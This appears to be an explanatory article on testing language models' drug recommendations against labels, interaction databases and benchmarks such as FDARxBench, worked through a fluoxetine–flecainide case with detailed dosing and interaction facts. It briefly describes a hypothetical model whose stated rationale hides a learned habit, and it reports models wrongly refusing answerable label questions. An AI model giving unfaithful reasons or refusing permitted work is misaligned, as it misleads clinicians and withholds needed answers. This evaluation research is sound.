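# Testing the Reliability of Drug Recommendations from Language Models

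## What a drug recommendation claims and what it can be checked against

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Doctors, pharmacists and patients now ask them which drug to start, stop, change or avoid, and at what dose. The model's proposal is a drug recommendation, and the reasons given for it are the treatment rationale. Researchers test either one by comparing it with a reference standard, which is a source they treat as correct, such as an official document, a database or clinicians' judgement. A short answer about one drug often contains half a dozen separate claims, and no single reference standard covers them all.

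### A patient on fluoxetine who may need flecainide

Suppose a 48-year-old woman who takes the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) develops atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers of the heart beat fast and irregularly. Her pulse is 145, her blood pressure is normal, and she has no heart failure. A cardiologist suggests the drug flecainide and schedules a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under exertion, for later. Her doctor asks a language model whether she can safely start flecainide now, at 100 mg twice a day.

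Flecainide slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Doctors use it to keep the heart in a normal rhythm, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1984, according to StatPearls (2026), a clinical reference work. The margin between a useful and a harmful amount is narrow, and the two ranges overlap. According to the prescribing information for one generic version, Hikma's *Flecainide Acetate Tablets, USP* (2024), most patients whom the drug helped had between 0.2 and 1 microgram per millilitre in their blood plasma just before the next dose, while slow heartbeat and faulty conduction became more common above 0.7 to 1 microgram per millilitre.

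The kidneys excrete about 30% of a flecainide dose unchanged, with a range of 10 to 50% between people. The body converts most of the rest into other substances, partly through the liver enzyme CYP2D6. Fluoxetine inhibits this enzyme, so a patient who takes both drugs may accumulate flecainide on a dose that would be ordinary for someone else. Flecainide has an average half-life of about 20 hours, and its level approaches a plateau only after three to five days, so a first day without problems is weak evidence that the dose is safe.

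In its flecainide label, Hikma warns that drugs that inhibit the enzyme might raise flecainide levels. It gives quinidine, another heart drug, as the example and doesn't mention fluoxetine. The fluoxetine label published by the FDA, whose interactions section dates from March 2026, lists flecainide among the drugs of greatest concern. It advises caution and starting flecainide at the low end of its dose range, even if the patient stopped fluoxetine up to five weeks earlier. The same passage rules out taking fluoxetine with thioridazine, an antipsychotic, but not with flecainide. A model's answer therefore overstates the label's warning if it calls the combination "contraindicated", and omits the warning if it reports no problem.

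The size of the effect in this woman is unknown. Neither the flecainide label nor the interaction section of the fluoxetine label has a figure for the combination. According to an older FDA label for fluoxetine (Prozac, 2008), about 7% of people have reduced CYP2D6 activity. Fluoxetine has little enzyme activity to block in these people, so adding it should change their flecainide level less, although that level may already be high.

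### Splitting a rationale into claims

Suppose the model gives this answer:

> She should not start flecainide today. It can prevent paroxysmal atrial fibrillation in patients without structural heart disease, and the starting dose is 50 mg every 12 hours. Second- or third-degree heart block rules it out unless the patient has a pacemaker. Fluoxetine can raise flecainide levels by inhibiting CYP2D6, the enzyme that helps break flecainide down. She needs an electrocardiogram, a potassium test and the echocardiogram first. Until then, she should take a beta blocker to slow her heart rate.

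A claim is one statement within a rationale that someone can check on its own. This answer contains at least seven.

| Claim | Kind | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flecainide can prevent paroxysmal atrial fibrillation if there is no structural heart disease | Indication | Hikma, Indications and Usage | Supported, if symptoms are disabling |
| The starting dose is 50 mg every 12 hours | Dose | Hikma, Dosage and Administration | Supported for this use |
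| Advanced heart block rules the drug out unless there is a pacemaker | Contraindication | Hikma, Contraindications | Supported |
| Fluoxetine can raise flecainide levels | Interaction | FDA fluoxetine label, or an interaction database | Supported |
| Fluoxetine inhibits CYP2D6, which helps to break flecainide down | Mechanism | FDA fluoxetine label, or a knowledge graph | Supported |
| She needs three tests first | Tests | Hikma, several sections | Partly stated, partly implied |
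| She should wait and take a beta blocker meanwhile | Judgement | A clinician who knows the case | No document settles it |

Even the claims that a label can settle need careful reading. The flecainide label lists the dose that the doctor asked about, 100 mg every 12 hours, as a starting dose for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm of the lower heart chambers. For paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, it is double the recommended starting dose. A program that only searched the label for "100 mg every 12 hours" would find a match and accept a wrong claim. Prescribing 100 mg as this woman's first dose would be off-label use, which means use for a purpose, patient group or dose that the label does not cover. Off-label prescribing is legal and sometimes sensible, but here it would mean a higher starting dose, which the fluoxetine label warns against.

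The indication may also be unconfirmed. "Paroxysmal" means that the fibrillation comes and goes, and at a first episode it may be too early to know whether it will. Hikma advises against the drug in chronic atrial fibrillation, so the rationale rests on an unstated assumption that the patient has the paroxysmal form.

Hikma's label states that doctors should correct high or low potassium before giving the drug. It only implies the need for the other two tests. An electrocardiogram shows heart block, and a doctor who must exclude structural heart disease needs some way to look for it, though the label doesn't specify a scan. A Canadian product monograph, *APO-FLECAINIDE (Flecainide Acetate Tablets)*, singles out patients with ischaemic heart disease or an ejection fraction below 40%, meaning that the heart's main chamber pumps out less than 40% of its blood at each beat. The scan that the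 cardiologist booked is directly relevant to the decision because an echocardiogram measures ejection fraction and exertion can reveal ischaemia.

The last claim is partly a judgment. Waiting has a downside if her symptoms are severe. Changing the antidepressant would eventually remove the interaction but could destabilize the depression that fluoxetine controls. She may also have views on taking a drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms. Hikma leaves this decision to the doctor, who should prescribe flecainide only if they judge it likely to do the patient more good than harm. Other parts of the advice can be checked against a label. A beta blocker may lower the risk that flecainide paradoxically speeds up the pulse, but the beta blocker propranolol raised flecainide levels by about 20% in healthy volunteers.

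*Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, a survey of medical AI by Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction between knowing facts and advising a patient. It sorts medical reasoning into five levels, adapted from a scheme that medical educators use to assess trainees. Recognising medical terms and concepts is level one, while recommending medication is level four because the model must combine evidence with the patient's circumstances and preferences. A test of drug facts therefore covers only part of what the woman's doctor has asked for.

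### Labels, databases and knowledge graphs

A drug label here means the full prescribing information that the FDA approves, a document of many pages. Manufacturers file it in a format called Structured Product Labeling, which gives each standard section a code. A program can therefore extract the Contraindications section from any label in this format by finding the code 34070-3. Other sections cover indications, dosage, warnings, drug interactions and adverse reactions, and the most serious risks go into a boxed warning. Flecainide's boxed warning, for example, describes a trial in people with a past heart attack and mild rhythm disturbances, in which 16 of 315 patients on the drug died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 7 of 309 on placebo.

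The section headings in a drug label don't fully indicate what each section contains. Hikma's flecainide label gives its advice against using the drug after a recent heart attack in the indications section and the boxed warning. The restriction to patients without structural heart disease is also under indications. A program that read only the contraindications section would miss both.

A curated drug database contains facts that expert editors select and maintain. The editors of an interaction database read trials, case reports and labels, then write an entry for a pair of drugs or a whole class. An entry typically identifies which drug's level changes and which drug causes the change, grades the severity, and suggests what to do, such as replacing fluoxetine with sertraline, which inhibits CYP2D6 only weakly. The entry combines information scattered across the two drugs' labels and is quicker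 to look up. The severity grade reflects the editors' judgement, and editors of different databases can disagree.

A knowledge graph breaks facts down further, into triples of subject, relation and object. The fluoxetine record in DrugMAP's *General Information of Drug* converts easily into this form. One triple is (fluoxetine, modulator of, serotonin transporter) and another is (fluoxetine, substrate of, CYP3A4). To check the mechanism in the woman's case, a program needs two triples that share an entity:

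- (fluoxetine, inhibits, CYP2D6)
- (CYP2D6, metabolises, flecainide)

Together they form a path from one drug to the other, which a program can compare with the steps of a model's explanation. The program must also compare the names of the relations. DrugMAP also correctly lists CYP2D6 among the enzymes that metabolise fluoxetine itself, but this does not show that fluoxetine blocks the enzyme from metabolising other drugs. A check that tested only whether the graph connects fluoxetine with CYP2D6 would wrongly accept this fact as proof of the blocking. Even the correct path does not include the dose, the size of the effect or anything about the patient.

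### Retrieval

A tester can use any of these sources to mark an answer afterwards, or a developer can give the model parts of one to use while answering. Retrieval is finding the right passages or records to give the model. It is one way of grounding a model, which means giving it a source to answer from or tying its claims to one.

Stanford and University of Washington researchers built the *FDARxBench* test with FDA staff (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). They prepared 700 drug labels for search by splitting them into passages at the subheadings, an average of about 46 per label. Each passage got an identifier so that a model could cite it and a program could check the citation. A search program then scores each passage against the question and returns the few with the highest scores. Keyword methods give higher scores to passages that share words with the question, especially rare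 words. Embedding methods convert the question and passage into lists of numbers and compare those, which can match a passage that expresses the same idea in other words.

The woman's case shows how retrieval can fail before the model writes anything. A keyword search for "fluoxetine" in the flecainide label finds nothing. Nor does a search for "CYP2D6", because the label uses an older spelling, "cytochrome P450IID6". The same search in the fluoxetine label finds the warning. If a developer has loaded only the flecainide label, the model has to draw on its training to identify the interaction, and an answer based strictly on the label will leave it out. Checking the claims a model made cannot reveal an omission, meaning a necessary drug, warning, test or dose change that the model left out.

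### Four properties that need separate tests

A good answer to the doctor's question has four properties: its claims are true, a source supports them by stating or implying them, the recommendation suits the patient, and the model's stated reason is the one that produced the answer. An answer can lack any one of these properties and still have the other three, as some invented variations on the case show.

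Suppose a database entry mistakenly attributes the interaction to a different enzyme, CYP3A4. The model reads the entry, repeats it and advises the doctor to hold off. The advice is sound, the source supports the claim about the enzyme, and the model did base its answer on the entry, but the claim is false. According to the FDA label, fluoxetine's effect on CYP3A4 is unlikely to matter in practice.

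Support is the only thing that fails when the model correctly explains that fluoxetine inhibits CYP2D6 but cites the flecainide label for it. Everything in the answer is true and the advice is good, but a doctor who checks the cited label will find no mention of fluoxetine. Errors like this mean that readers can no longer use citations to tell a sound claim from an invented one.

Suitability would fail if the woman's notes also recorded a heart attack three weeks ago and the model recommended flecainide at 50 mg every 12 hours, on the grounds that this is the labelled starting dose and that the fluoxetine label specifies a low one. Both statements are true and supported, and the model did reason from them. The recommendation is still dangerous because the model did not consider the heart attack, yet a test that marks each claim separately would give the answer full marks.

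The hardest property to observe is whether the stated reason led to the recommendation. A model might have learned to answer "no" whenever a question begins with "Can you safely". It could advise against flecainide and then explain CYP2D6 accurately. The answer would contain no sign of the habit, and a pharmacist would approve it. The fault would appear only in other cases, such as when the model advises against a harmless drug, so researchers need to experiment on the model to find it.

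### Precision, recall and agreement

Most results in this field are reported using a few statistics, which one small example can introduce. Suppose a program reads 100 claims and flags those it judges unsupported by their cited source. A pharmacist reads the same claims, and the pharmacist's judgments count as correct.

| | Pharmacist flags | Pharmacist passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 15 | 10 | 25 |
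| Program passes | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the program's flags that are right: 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the real problems that the program caught: 15 of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The program and the pharmacist gave the same verdict on 85 claims, so their raw agreement is 85%. This sounds better than it is. A program that never flagged anything would agree with the pharmacist on 80 claims and catch no problems at all. The statistic kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If both had flagged at random at their own rates, they would both have flagged 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of claims and both passed 0.75 × 0.80 = 60%, which makes 65% in all. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance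 that they covered:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

In retrieval, recall also means the share of the needed passages that the search returned. In the tests by Xiong and colleagues, keyword search beat the embedding methods, and an equal mix of keyword search and one embedding method did slightly better. For questions that one section of a label could answer, the top passage from this mix gave a recall of 0.58. With ten passages, more than a fifth of an average label, recall rose to 0.81, so a model that received them would still have lacked about a fifth of the evidence.

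Xiong and colleagues also had three FDA reviewers judge whether each of 50 questions written by a language model was worth keeping. Pairs of reviewers agreed 88% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.72 (Fleiss' version, which handles more than two raters). Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. A model then made the same judgements, which were compared with the reviewers' majority. It kept nearly every question the majority wanted (recall 0.97), but the majority would have discarded about one in four of those it kept (precision 0.76). Its F1 was 0.85.

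Swapping precision and recall doesn't change F1, so an F1 of 0.85 doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives were more common. Either kind of error may be tolerable in a filter on test questions. In a program that looks for dangerous drug combinations, low precision means needless alarms, and low recall means that patients like this woman get the drug without a warning.

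## Drug labels and interaction databases as standards of correctness

A test counts a drug recommendation as wrong when it conflicts with the reference standard, so gaps and errors in the standard cause errors in the score. Many automated checks use FDA labels or a curated interaction database as the standard, and both are incomplete. About a fifth of US prescriptions are for uses that the drug's label does not list. Three interaction databases used to screen the same prescriptions may agree on fewer than one in ten of the drug pairs they flag.

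### What FDA approval establishes

A drug company drafts the label and the FDA reviews it. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines*, the review team typically includes doctors, pharmacologists, statisticians and safety specialists. If the agency and the company cannot agree on the text, the agency refuses the application. A use appears under Indications and Usage only if substantial evidence shows that the drug works for it and the benefits outweigh the risks. A contraindication is a situation in which doctors must not use the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit.

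Approval is strong evidence for the uses on a drug's label, but the absence of a use is only weak evidence against it. The use may have failed in trials, or nobody may have tested it, or no company may have applied for approval. Applying takes time and money that a company may never recover, as Lopez-Martinez notes in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion* (2024), and makers of generic drugs may lack the funds.

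The US Supreme Court has called off-label prescribing "an accepted and necessary corollary" of the FDA's mission, according to *Informed Consent and Shared Decision-Making*, an article about whether doctors should tell patients that a prescription is off-label.

### Good treatments that a label check marks wrong

The usual estimate is that 21% of US prescriptions are off-label. It comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* by Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), a study of 160 common drugs that used data from 2001. The estimate calls for caution because it is old and because the share varies greatly between fields. In the same study, it was 46% for cardiac drugs. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* cites estimates of 50 to 75% for cancer therapies, and an estimate that 62% of children's outpatient visits end in at least one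 off-label prescription. Within six months of a new drug's approval, off-label use made up as much as 43% of prescriptions, according to research cited in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*.

If a model prescribed exactly as American doctors did in 2001, a test that counted every off-label recommendation as an error would give it an error rate of 21%. Many of those errors would be fairly marked, since more than 70% of off-label uses lack evidence of efficacy, according to research cited in the article on data disclosures. If that share applies here, about 6% of all the model's prescriptions would be counted as errors despite having some evidence behind them.

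Lopez-Martinez built an automated check of this kind. He gave a drug's label and a shopper's question about the drug to Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Combining 100 question templates with 143 known off-label uses of 35 drugs produced 14,300 questions. A program picked out the diseases named in each answer and compared them with the approved indications in the FDA's label database. If a disease was not an approved indication, a second language model judged whether the answer amounted to a recommendation. The program flagged 15.4% of the answers. Its precision was 0.86 and its recall 0.80 when measured against human annotations of 2,000 answers.

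Those two figures measure how well the program detects off-label recommendations, not whether the recommendations were bad medicine. For example, the program flagged citalopram for panic disorder. Doctors commonly treat panic disorder with the class of antidepressants that includes citalopram and fluoxetine. The UK regulator has approved citalopram for the condition, but the US label lists only depression. Because the program checks against the US label, it flags an answer that follows the UK one.

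The check makes more sense as a legal safeguard for a shopping assistant, because US law prohibits companies from promoting off-label uses. It also covers only one kind of off-label use and does not account for dose, age or contraindications, so it would have passed flecainide at double the labelled starting dose.

### Warnings that reach the label late

A company must update a label when new information makes it inaccurate, false or misleading, and the FDA can order a change when it learns of a serious risk. The agency approves hundreds of safety changes a year, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. RAPS's *Essentials of Healthcare Product Labeling*, a handbook for regulatory staff, describes a formal process that allows up to 30 days of discussion after the FDA asks for a change, then up to 15 more for a decision.

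Figures for the whole delay are scarce. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* gives dates for three drugs whose serious harms became known after launch:

| Drug and harm | US launch | First FDA advisory | Label change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telithromycin, severe liver injury | April 2004 | January 2006 | June 2006 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | March 2006 | November 2007 | January 2008 |
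| Exenatide, pancreatitis | April 2005 | October 2007 | January 2008 |

The labels changed two to five months after the first advisory and about two to three years after launch. Three drugs are too few for an average. A study of British patient records, *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators*, notes that little information exists on when adverse events were added to labels. The study found 14 statistical signs of possible harm in data from 1997 and 1998, and labels at the time did not list five of them.

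A poor recommendation can pass a test based on an outdated drug label. In January 2006, the FDA issued an advisory about liver injury in patients taking telithromycin, an antibiotic for respiratory infections. Suppose that in March a model had recommended the drug for a mild infection that an older antibiotic would have cleared, without mentioning liver injury. A test that compared the answer with the label's warnings would have missed the omission, because those warnings did not yet include liver injury.

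The FDA explains that a drug label gets a new revision date even when the company only corrects a typing error or changes its address. The date therefore doesn't show whether the label's content is current.

### Different labels for the same drug

DailyMed, the US National Library of Medicine's website for current labels, may have several entries for one drug because each manufacturer files its own. A generic drug's label must match the brand's except for certain permitted differences, as Chan of the FDA explains in *Best Practices for Generic Drug Labeling* (2025). When the brand's label changes, the FDA expects generic makers to update theirs "at the earliest time possible". But under an FDA procedure (2023), a new generic can in some cases go on sale with the older text if the brand's changes did not affect the Warnings section and the maker promises to submit the new text within 60 days.

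Duke and colleagues at the Indiana University School of Medicine (2012) used a program to extract the adverse reactions from 9,105 labels and compare the lists for equivalent drugs. Among drugs with more than one manufacturer, 68% had discrepancies, though most of the discrepancies were small. The standard deviation in the number of listed reactions was 0.8 for the median drug but averaged 4.4, so a minority of drugs had very large gaps. The program was 94% accurate in an earlier study, and some of the small differences may be its mistakes. The researchers themselves read the labels for the 25 drugs with the largest gaps and found missing tables, outdated reports and formatting faults.

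European product information has similar problems. *The Quality and Reliability of Information in the Summaries of Product Characteristics* describes an analysis of 31 medicines in which more than 60% had critical differences between the product information for the original and generic versions. The contraindications section differed for 14 of the 31.

Labels are especially likely to become outdated when the original brand leaves the market. In *New warning rule for users of generic drugs is left in limbo* (Los Angeles Times, 2016), consumer advocates said that several hundred drugs had lost their original brand, leaving no manufacturer legally responsible for adding new warnings. A rule the FDA proposed in 2013 would have let generic makers update safety information themselves, but the agency withdrew it in 2018 (Brennan, *FDA Withdraws Proposed Rule on Generic Label Changes*, 2018). The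 FDA has been revising outdated labels of generic cancer drugs since that year, according to Pink Sheet's *Oncology Drug Safety Is Key Focus In US FDA's Generic Label Updates*.

### How far interaction databases agree

Interaction databases are an even less consistent answer key than drug labels, although their editors combine labels with trials and case reports.

*Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues, 2017) compared the full contents of three commercial products. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) did the same for the British National Formulary (BNF), the French medicines agency's Thesaurus and the American database Micromedex. Other studies looked up the drugs that real patients were taking. *Screening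 for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* (Hecker, Frahm and colleagues, 2022) checked the medication of 627 German patients. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates.

| Study | Databases | Pairs in at least one | In all three | In only one |
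|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | First DataBank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million | 5% | 79% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues | BNF, Thesaurus, Micromedex | 121,351 | 5.7% | 78% |
| Hecker and colleagues | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 18.9% | 53% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 9.4% | 70% |

The first total is so large because Fung and colleagues counted each product separately, so one pair of ingredients can appear many times. Some of the mismatch between the full databases arises because they cover different drugs. When Kontsioti and colleagues kept only the 690 ingredients that all three sources covered, the share of pairs found in all three rose from 5.7% to 15.6%, but more than half still appeared in only one source.

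The counts from Shareef and colleagues show how such differences would affect a test score. Micromedex, a reference work that clinicians widely use, listed 414 of the pairs in the study's prescriptions, Lexicomp listed 582, and 235 were in both. If Micromedex were a model scored with Lexicomp as the answer key, its precision would be 235/414, or 0.57, its recall would be 235/582, or 0.40, and its F1 score would be 0.47.

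Agreement on severity is also low in some comparisons. For the 107 pairs in all three databases, Shareef and colleagues found a kappa of 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for the recommended action. All three databases gave the same severity to 39 of these pairs. In the study by Hecker and colleagues, the databases gave the same severity to 55 of 318 shared pairs. Of the 336 pairs that at least one database rated severe, all three rated only six severe. One of the six was citalopram with flecainide, so replacing fluoxetine with citalopram would not remove the concern for the woman with atrial fibrillation.

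Fung and colleagues had a more favourable result, with their three databases agreeing on severity more often than they disagreed, especially about contraindicated pairs. Each database also covered at least 99.8% of the alerts from a US government list of highly significant interactions. Kontsioti and colleagues likewise found that critical interactions were more likely to appear in several sources. A test limited to the most dangerous combinations therefore has a much more reliable answer key than one that includes every listed interaction.

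### Why the databases differ

Editors require different levels of evidence. The BNF includes interactions supported by formal studies, by a few case reports, or by theory alone, such as a prediction from laboratory work or from a similar drug. An editor who required controlled studies would leave many of these out. Some sources also have entries for whole drug classes, and one such entry becomes many pairs when a researcher lists every drug in the class.

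Severity scales can measure different things. In the BNF, "severe" describes a possible outcome, such as a life-threatening event or permanent harm. The Thesaurus grades what the doctor should do, from "contraindicated" down to "take into consideration". Researchers who convert both to one scale must decide which outcome corresponds to which instruction, and their choices affect the agreement they report. Editors using similar scales can also differ in strictness. In the German study, Stockley's rated 37% of its pairs severe, while MediQ rated 0.9% of its pairs severe.

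Differences in timing add to the mismatch between sources. The publisher of Stockley's updates it monthly, while the French agency revises the Thesaurus once a year. Kontsioti and colleagues compared a BNF copy from June 2018 with a Thesaurus edition from September 2019, so some of the disagreements they found may reflect changes made during those 15 months.

A missing entry can mean that editors found no interaction or that they never looked. MediQ distinguishes the two, but Hecker and colleagues merged them for simplicity. Whole drugs can be missing too: *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* found 43 psychiatric and related drugs that Drugs.com did not index. Knowledge graphs have the same problem with missing relations. Missing entries also affect *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tests language models by offering a choice of three drugs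 for a simulated patient. The safe option is a drug that treats the condition and has no matching contraindication or interaction in the benchmark's own database, so the test can reward a dangerous choice if an entry is missing.

Agreement between databases can be weaker evidence than it looks. According to *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*, Drugs.com draws on Multum and Micromedex, so an interaction listed in both Drugs.com and Micromedex may rest on one editor's decision.

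### One answer scored against two databases

Suppose a model reads a set of prescriptions and flags ten drug pairs as major interactions. The model is hypothetical, but the severity ratings below come from examples published by Shareef and colleagues.

| Pair the model flags as major | Micromedex | Lexicomp |
|---|---|---|
| Apixaban and clopidogrel | Major | Major |
| Digoxin and amiodarone | Major | Major |
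| Apixaban and diltiazem | Major | Major |
| Aspirin and rivaroxaban | Major | Major |
| Carbamazepine and rivaroxaban | Major | Major |
| Apixaban and celecoxib | Major | Moderate |
| Apixaban and amiodarone | Major | Moderate |
| Diclofenac and rivaroxaban | Major | Minor |
| Atorvastatin and dabigatran | Major | Minor |
| Spironolactone and valsartan | Moderate | Major |

Micromedex supports nine of the model's ten flags, a precision of 0.90, and Lexicomp supports six, a precision of 0.60. For the same ten flags, a tester who required both databases to rate a pair as major would report 0.50, and one who accepted either would report 1.00. Micromedex recommends avoiding atorvastatin with dabigatran, while Lexicomp recommends no action, so the choice of database determines whether flagging that pair counts as preventing harm or as a false alarm.

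Recall also changes with the choice of database. Of the 107 pairs that all three databases list, Micromedex rates 65 as major and Lexicomp rates 17. A model that reproduced Lexicomp's ratings perfectly would find at most 17 of the 65 pairs that Micromedex rates as major, a recall of at most 0.26.

A test that takes its correct answers from one database can mark a model wrong for following another. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took the categories for 750 scenarios from LexiDrug and had three pharmacists review them. In one task, the model had to accept the LexiDrug category for a drug pair and reject a randomly chosen wrong one. A model that had learned the stricter ratings in Micromedex, another database, could fail such items even if it understood the drugs. Blotske and colleagues acknowledge that other references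 may classify some interactions differently.

Their pharmacists' review still guards against worse errors. In DDI-Corpus, a large older collection built from DrugBank and research abstracts, they found the combination of aspirin and anti-inflammatory painkillers labeled both as unrelated and as needing advice. The corpus also labeled warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand name for warfarin.

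### The case for labels, and better answer keys

Labels have practical advantages over most databases. Anyone can read them for free, whereas Micromedex and Lexicomp require subscriptions. The FDA's Drugs@FDA site keeps earlier versions along with approval letters and reviews, so another researcher can find the label text used to score a model's answer. Companies are also legally required to correct a label that has become false or misleading. Labels are most useful for catching direct contradictions. A model that recommends a drug in a situation listed under Contraindications has probably made a serious error. If the label doesn't mention a recommendation, a second source is needed to judge it.

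Radley and colleagues divided drug uses into approved uses, off-label uses with strong scientific support, and off-label uses with little or none. A test that used these categories instead of a simple pass or fail could accept a well-supported off-label treatment and still penalise a speculative one. US health policy already makes a similar distinction, since Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, can cover off-label uses supported by certain reference works, including Micromedex.

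*A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* uses dated label changes to record when each adverse reaction was added to a drug's label, so a tester can tell whether a model missed a warning or answered before the warning existed. Xiong and colleagues' *FDARxBench* uses a fixed snapshot of labels. This keeps scores comparable between models, but a model that correctly reports a newer warning may lose marks.

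Hecker and colleagues recommend that clinicians consult more than one interaction database, and testers could do the same. Counting a drug pair if any source lists it catches more real interactions but also includes more trivial ones. Fung and colleagues estimated that their three databases would generate 25, 84 and 145 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, so combining them would generate at least 145. Requiring all sources to agree has the opposite effect and would discard about 90% of the pairs that Shareef and colleagues found.

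More uniform sources would reduce the need for such choices. Duke proposed a central list of side effects that every manufacturer's label would refer to, and Shareef and colleagues suggest that regulators create a shared standard for interactions. Until one exists, a tester can put disputed items in a separate category. The model in the worked example would then have five confirmed flags, five disputed ones and none that both databases reject. Pharmacists could review the five disputed flags using the patient's details, although clinicians do not always agree either.

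## Tests of answers against drug labels and cited sources

Researchers test models against drug labels in two main ways. They can ask questions that a label answers and compare each reply with a prepared answer. They can also let a model write freely, split its text into claims and look for each claim in the label. Prepared answers make models easy to compare, but a good reply can lose marks if the question writer did not foresee it. Checking claims works for any reply, but it does not detect information that the model left out.

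### Questions written from 700 labels

*FDARxBench* uses prepared answers. Xiong and colleagues designed its 17,223 questions around the work of FDA staff who assess generic drugs and must find specific facts in long labels. Each question concerns a single label. To choose the labels, they took those of prescription drugs, removed creams, inhalers and similar products, and drew at random from the rest.

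| Type | Questions | Where the answer is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 9,888 | One section of the label | The starting dose of Wakix for adults |
| Multi-step | 3,400 | Two sections of the same label | The peak blood level after 10 mg of dextroamphetamine, compared with the strength of the oral solution |
| Unanswerable | 3,935 | Nowhere, so the model should refuse | How to monitor BNP, a blood marker of heart failure, in patients taking New Day |

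GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the multi-step questions and some of the factual ones. It generated each question and its answer from one or two passages of a label. Other factual questions, such as what a drug treats, came from templates. To make an unanswerable question, a program filled a template with a medical term that does not appear in the label, and a model reworded the result.

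The flecainide label uses an older name for the enzyme CYP2D6, so a question about CYP2D6 would wrongly count as unanswerable from that label. Xiong and colleagues also had a language model check the unanswerable questions, which may have caught such mistakes.

The other questions also went through filters. A program discarded any that did not name the drug or whose answer shared too few words with the passage. A language model then judged whether the passage supported the answer, whether the topic mattered to regulators and whether the question was well formed. Multi-step questions were the most problematic, because GPT-4o-mini often joined two unrelated facts. One rejected question asked about the breast cancer risk of a contraceptive and how the manufacturer supplies it. The dextroamphetamine question in the table passed, although it also puts two facts side by side. In a sample of 20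 multi-step questions, human annotators accepted only a third of those that the model had judged well formed, so the multi-step scores are less trustworthy than the factual ones.

### Scores with and without the label

Ten models answered the questions under three conditions: with no label, with the whole label, and with only the passage or passages that the question came from. These are the average shares of correct answers:

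| | No label | Whole label | Right passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22% | 53% | 79% |
| Multi-step | 34% | 40% | 74% |

Five of the models have open weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Ministral 3 14B, Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B. The others were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. When given the whole label, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on factual questions (56%) and Qwen3 32B scored highest on multi-step ones (47%).

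Scores have been published only for these ten models, all of which are older than today's leading models. In March 2026 Russ Altman, one of the researchers behind the test, presented a model that his team had trained on part of the questions and tested on the rest. The FDA's announcement, *Large Language Models for Interrogating Drug Labels* (2026), contains no figures.

The low scores without a label show that these models had not memorised much label text. Their knowledge of drug safety may be especially limited. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, tested five versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, on five-option questions about indications (what a drug treats) and contraindications (who must avoid it). From the smallest version (0.5 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), accuracy rose by 18.3 points on indications but only 5 points on contraindications, where it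 stayed close to chance.

A likely reason is the text that such models learn from. Rayeed and colleagues checked whether Wikipedia articles and research abstracts mentioned a sample of indications and contraindications for 574 drugs. They found 29% of the indications in at least one of these sources, but only 16% of the contraindications, while FDA labels covered both about equally. Directing safety questions to the FDA label raised accuracy by 15.8 points when the label stated the fact. Larger models may have learned more contraindications, but the result is a good reason to supply the label instead of relying on a model's memory.

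### Why the whole label lowers the score

Models did much worse with the whole label than with the right passage alone, even though the label includes that passage. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of long documents. Models made more errors on longer labels, with a rank correlation of −0.57 between label length and average factual score (−1 would mean that a longer label always scored lower). But the average label has about 7,700 tokens (words or parts of words), a small fraction of the 128,000 that Llama 3.1 can take in.

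The two conditions differed in their instructions as well as in length. With the whole label, the model was told to list the passages that supported its answer, and to reply "NOT_ANSWERABLE" if the label did not settle the question. With the right passage, it was given neither instruction. A model could therefore lose marks on the whole label by refusing to answer, an option it was not given with the passage.

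When given the whole label, the average model wrongly refused to answer 17% of the factual questions and 28% of the multi-step ones, and these refusals counted as failures to answer. Of the questions they attempted, models correctly answered about 64% of the factual ones (53 of every 83) and 56% of the multi-step ones (40 of every 72). Scores were lower with the whole label than with the right passage, by 27 points for factual questions and 34 for multi-step ones, and false refusals could account for more than half of that drop.

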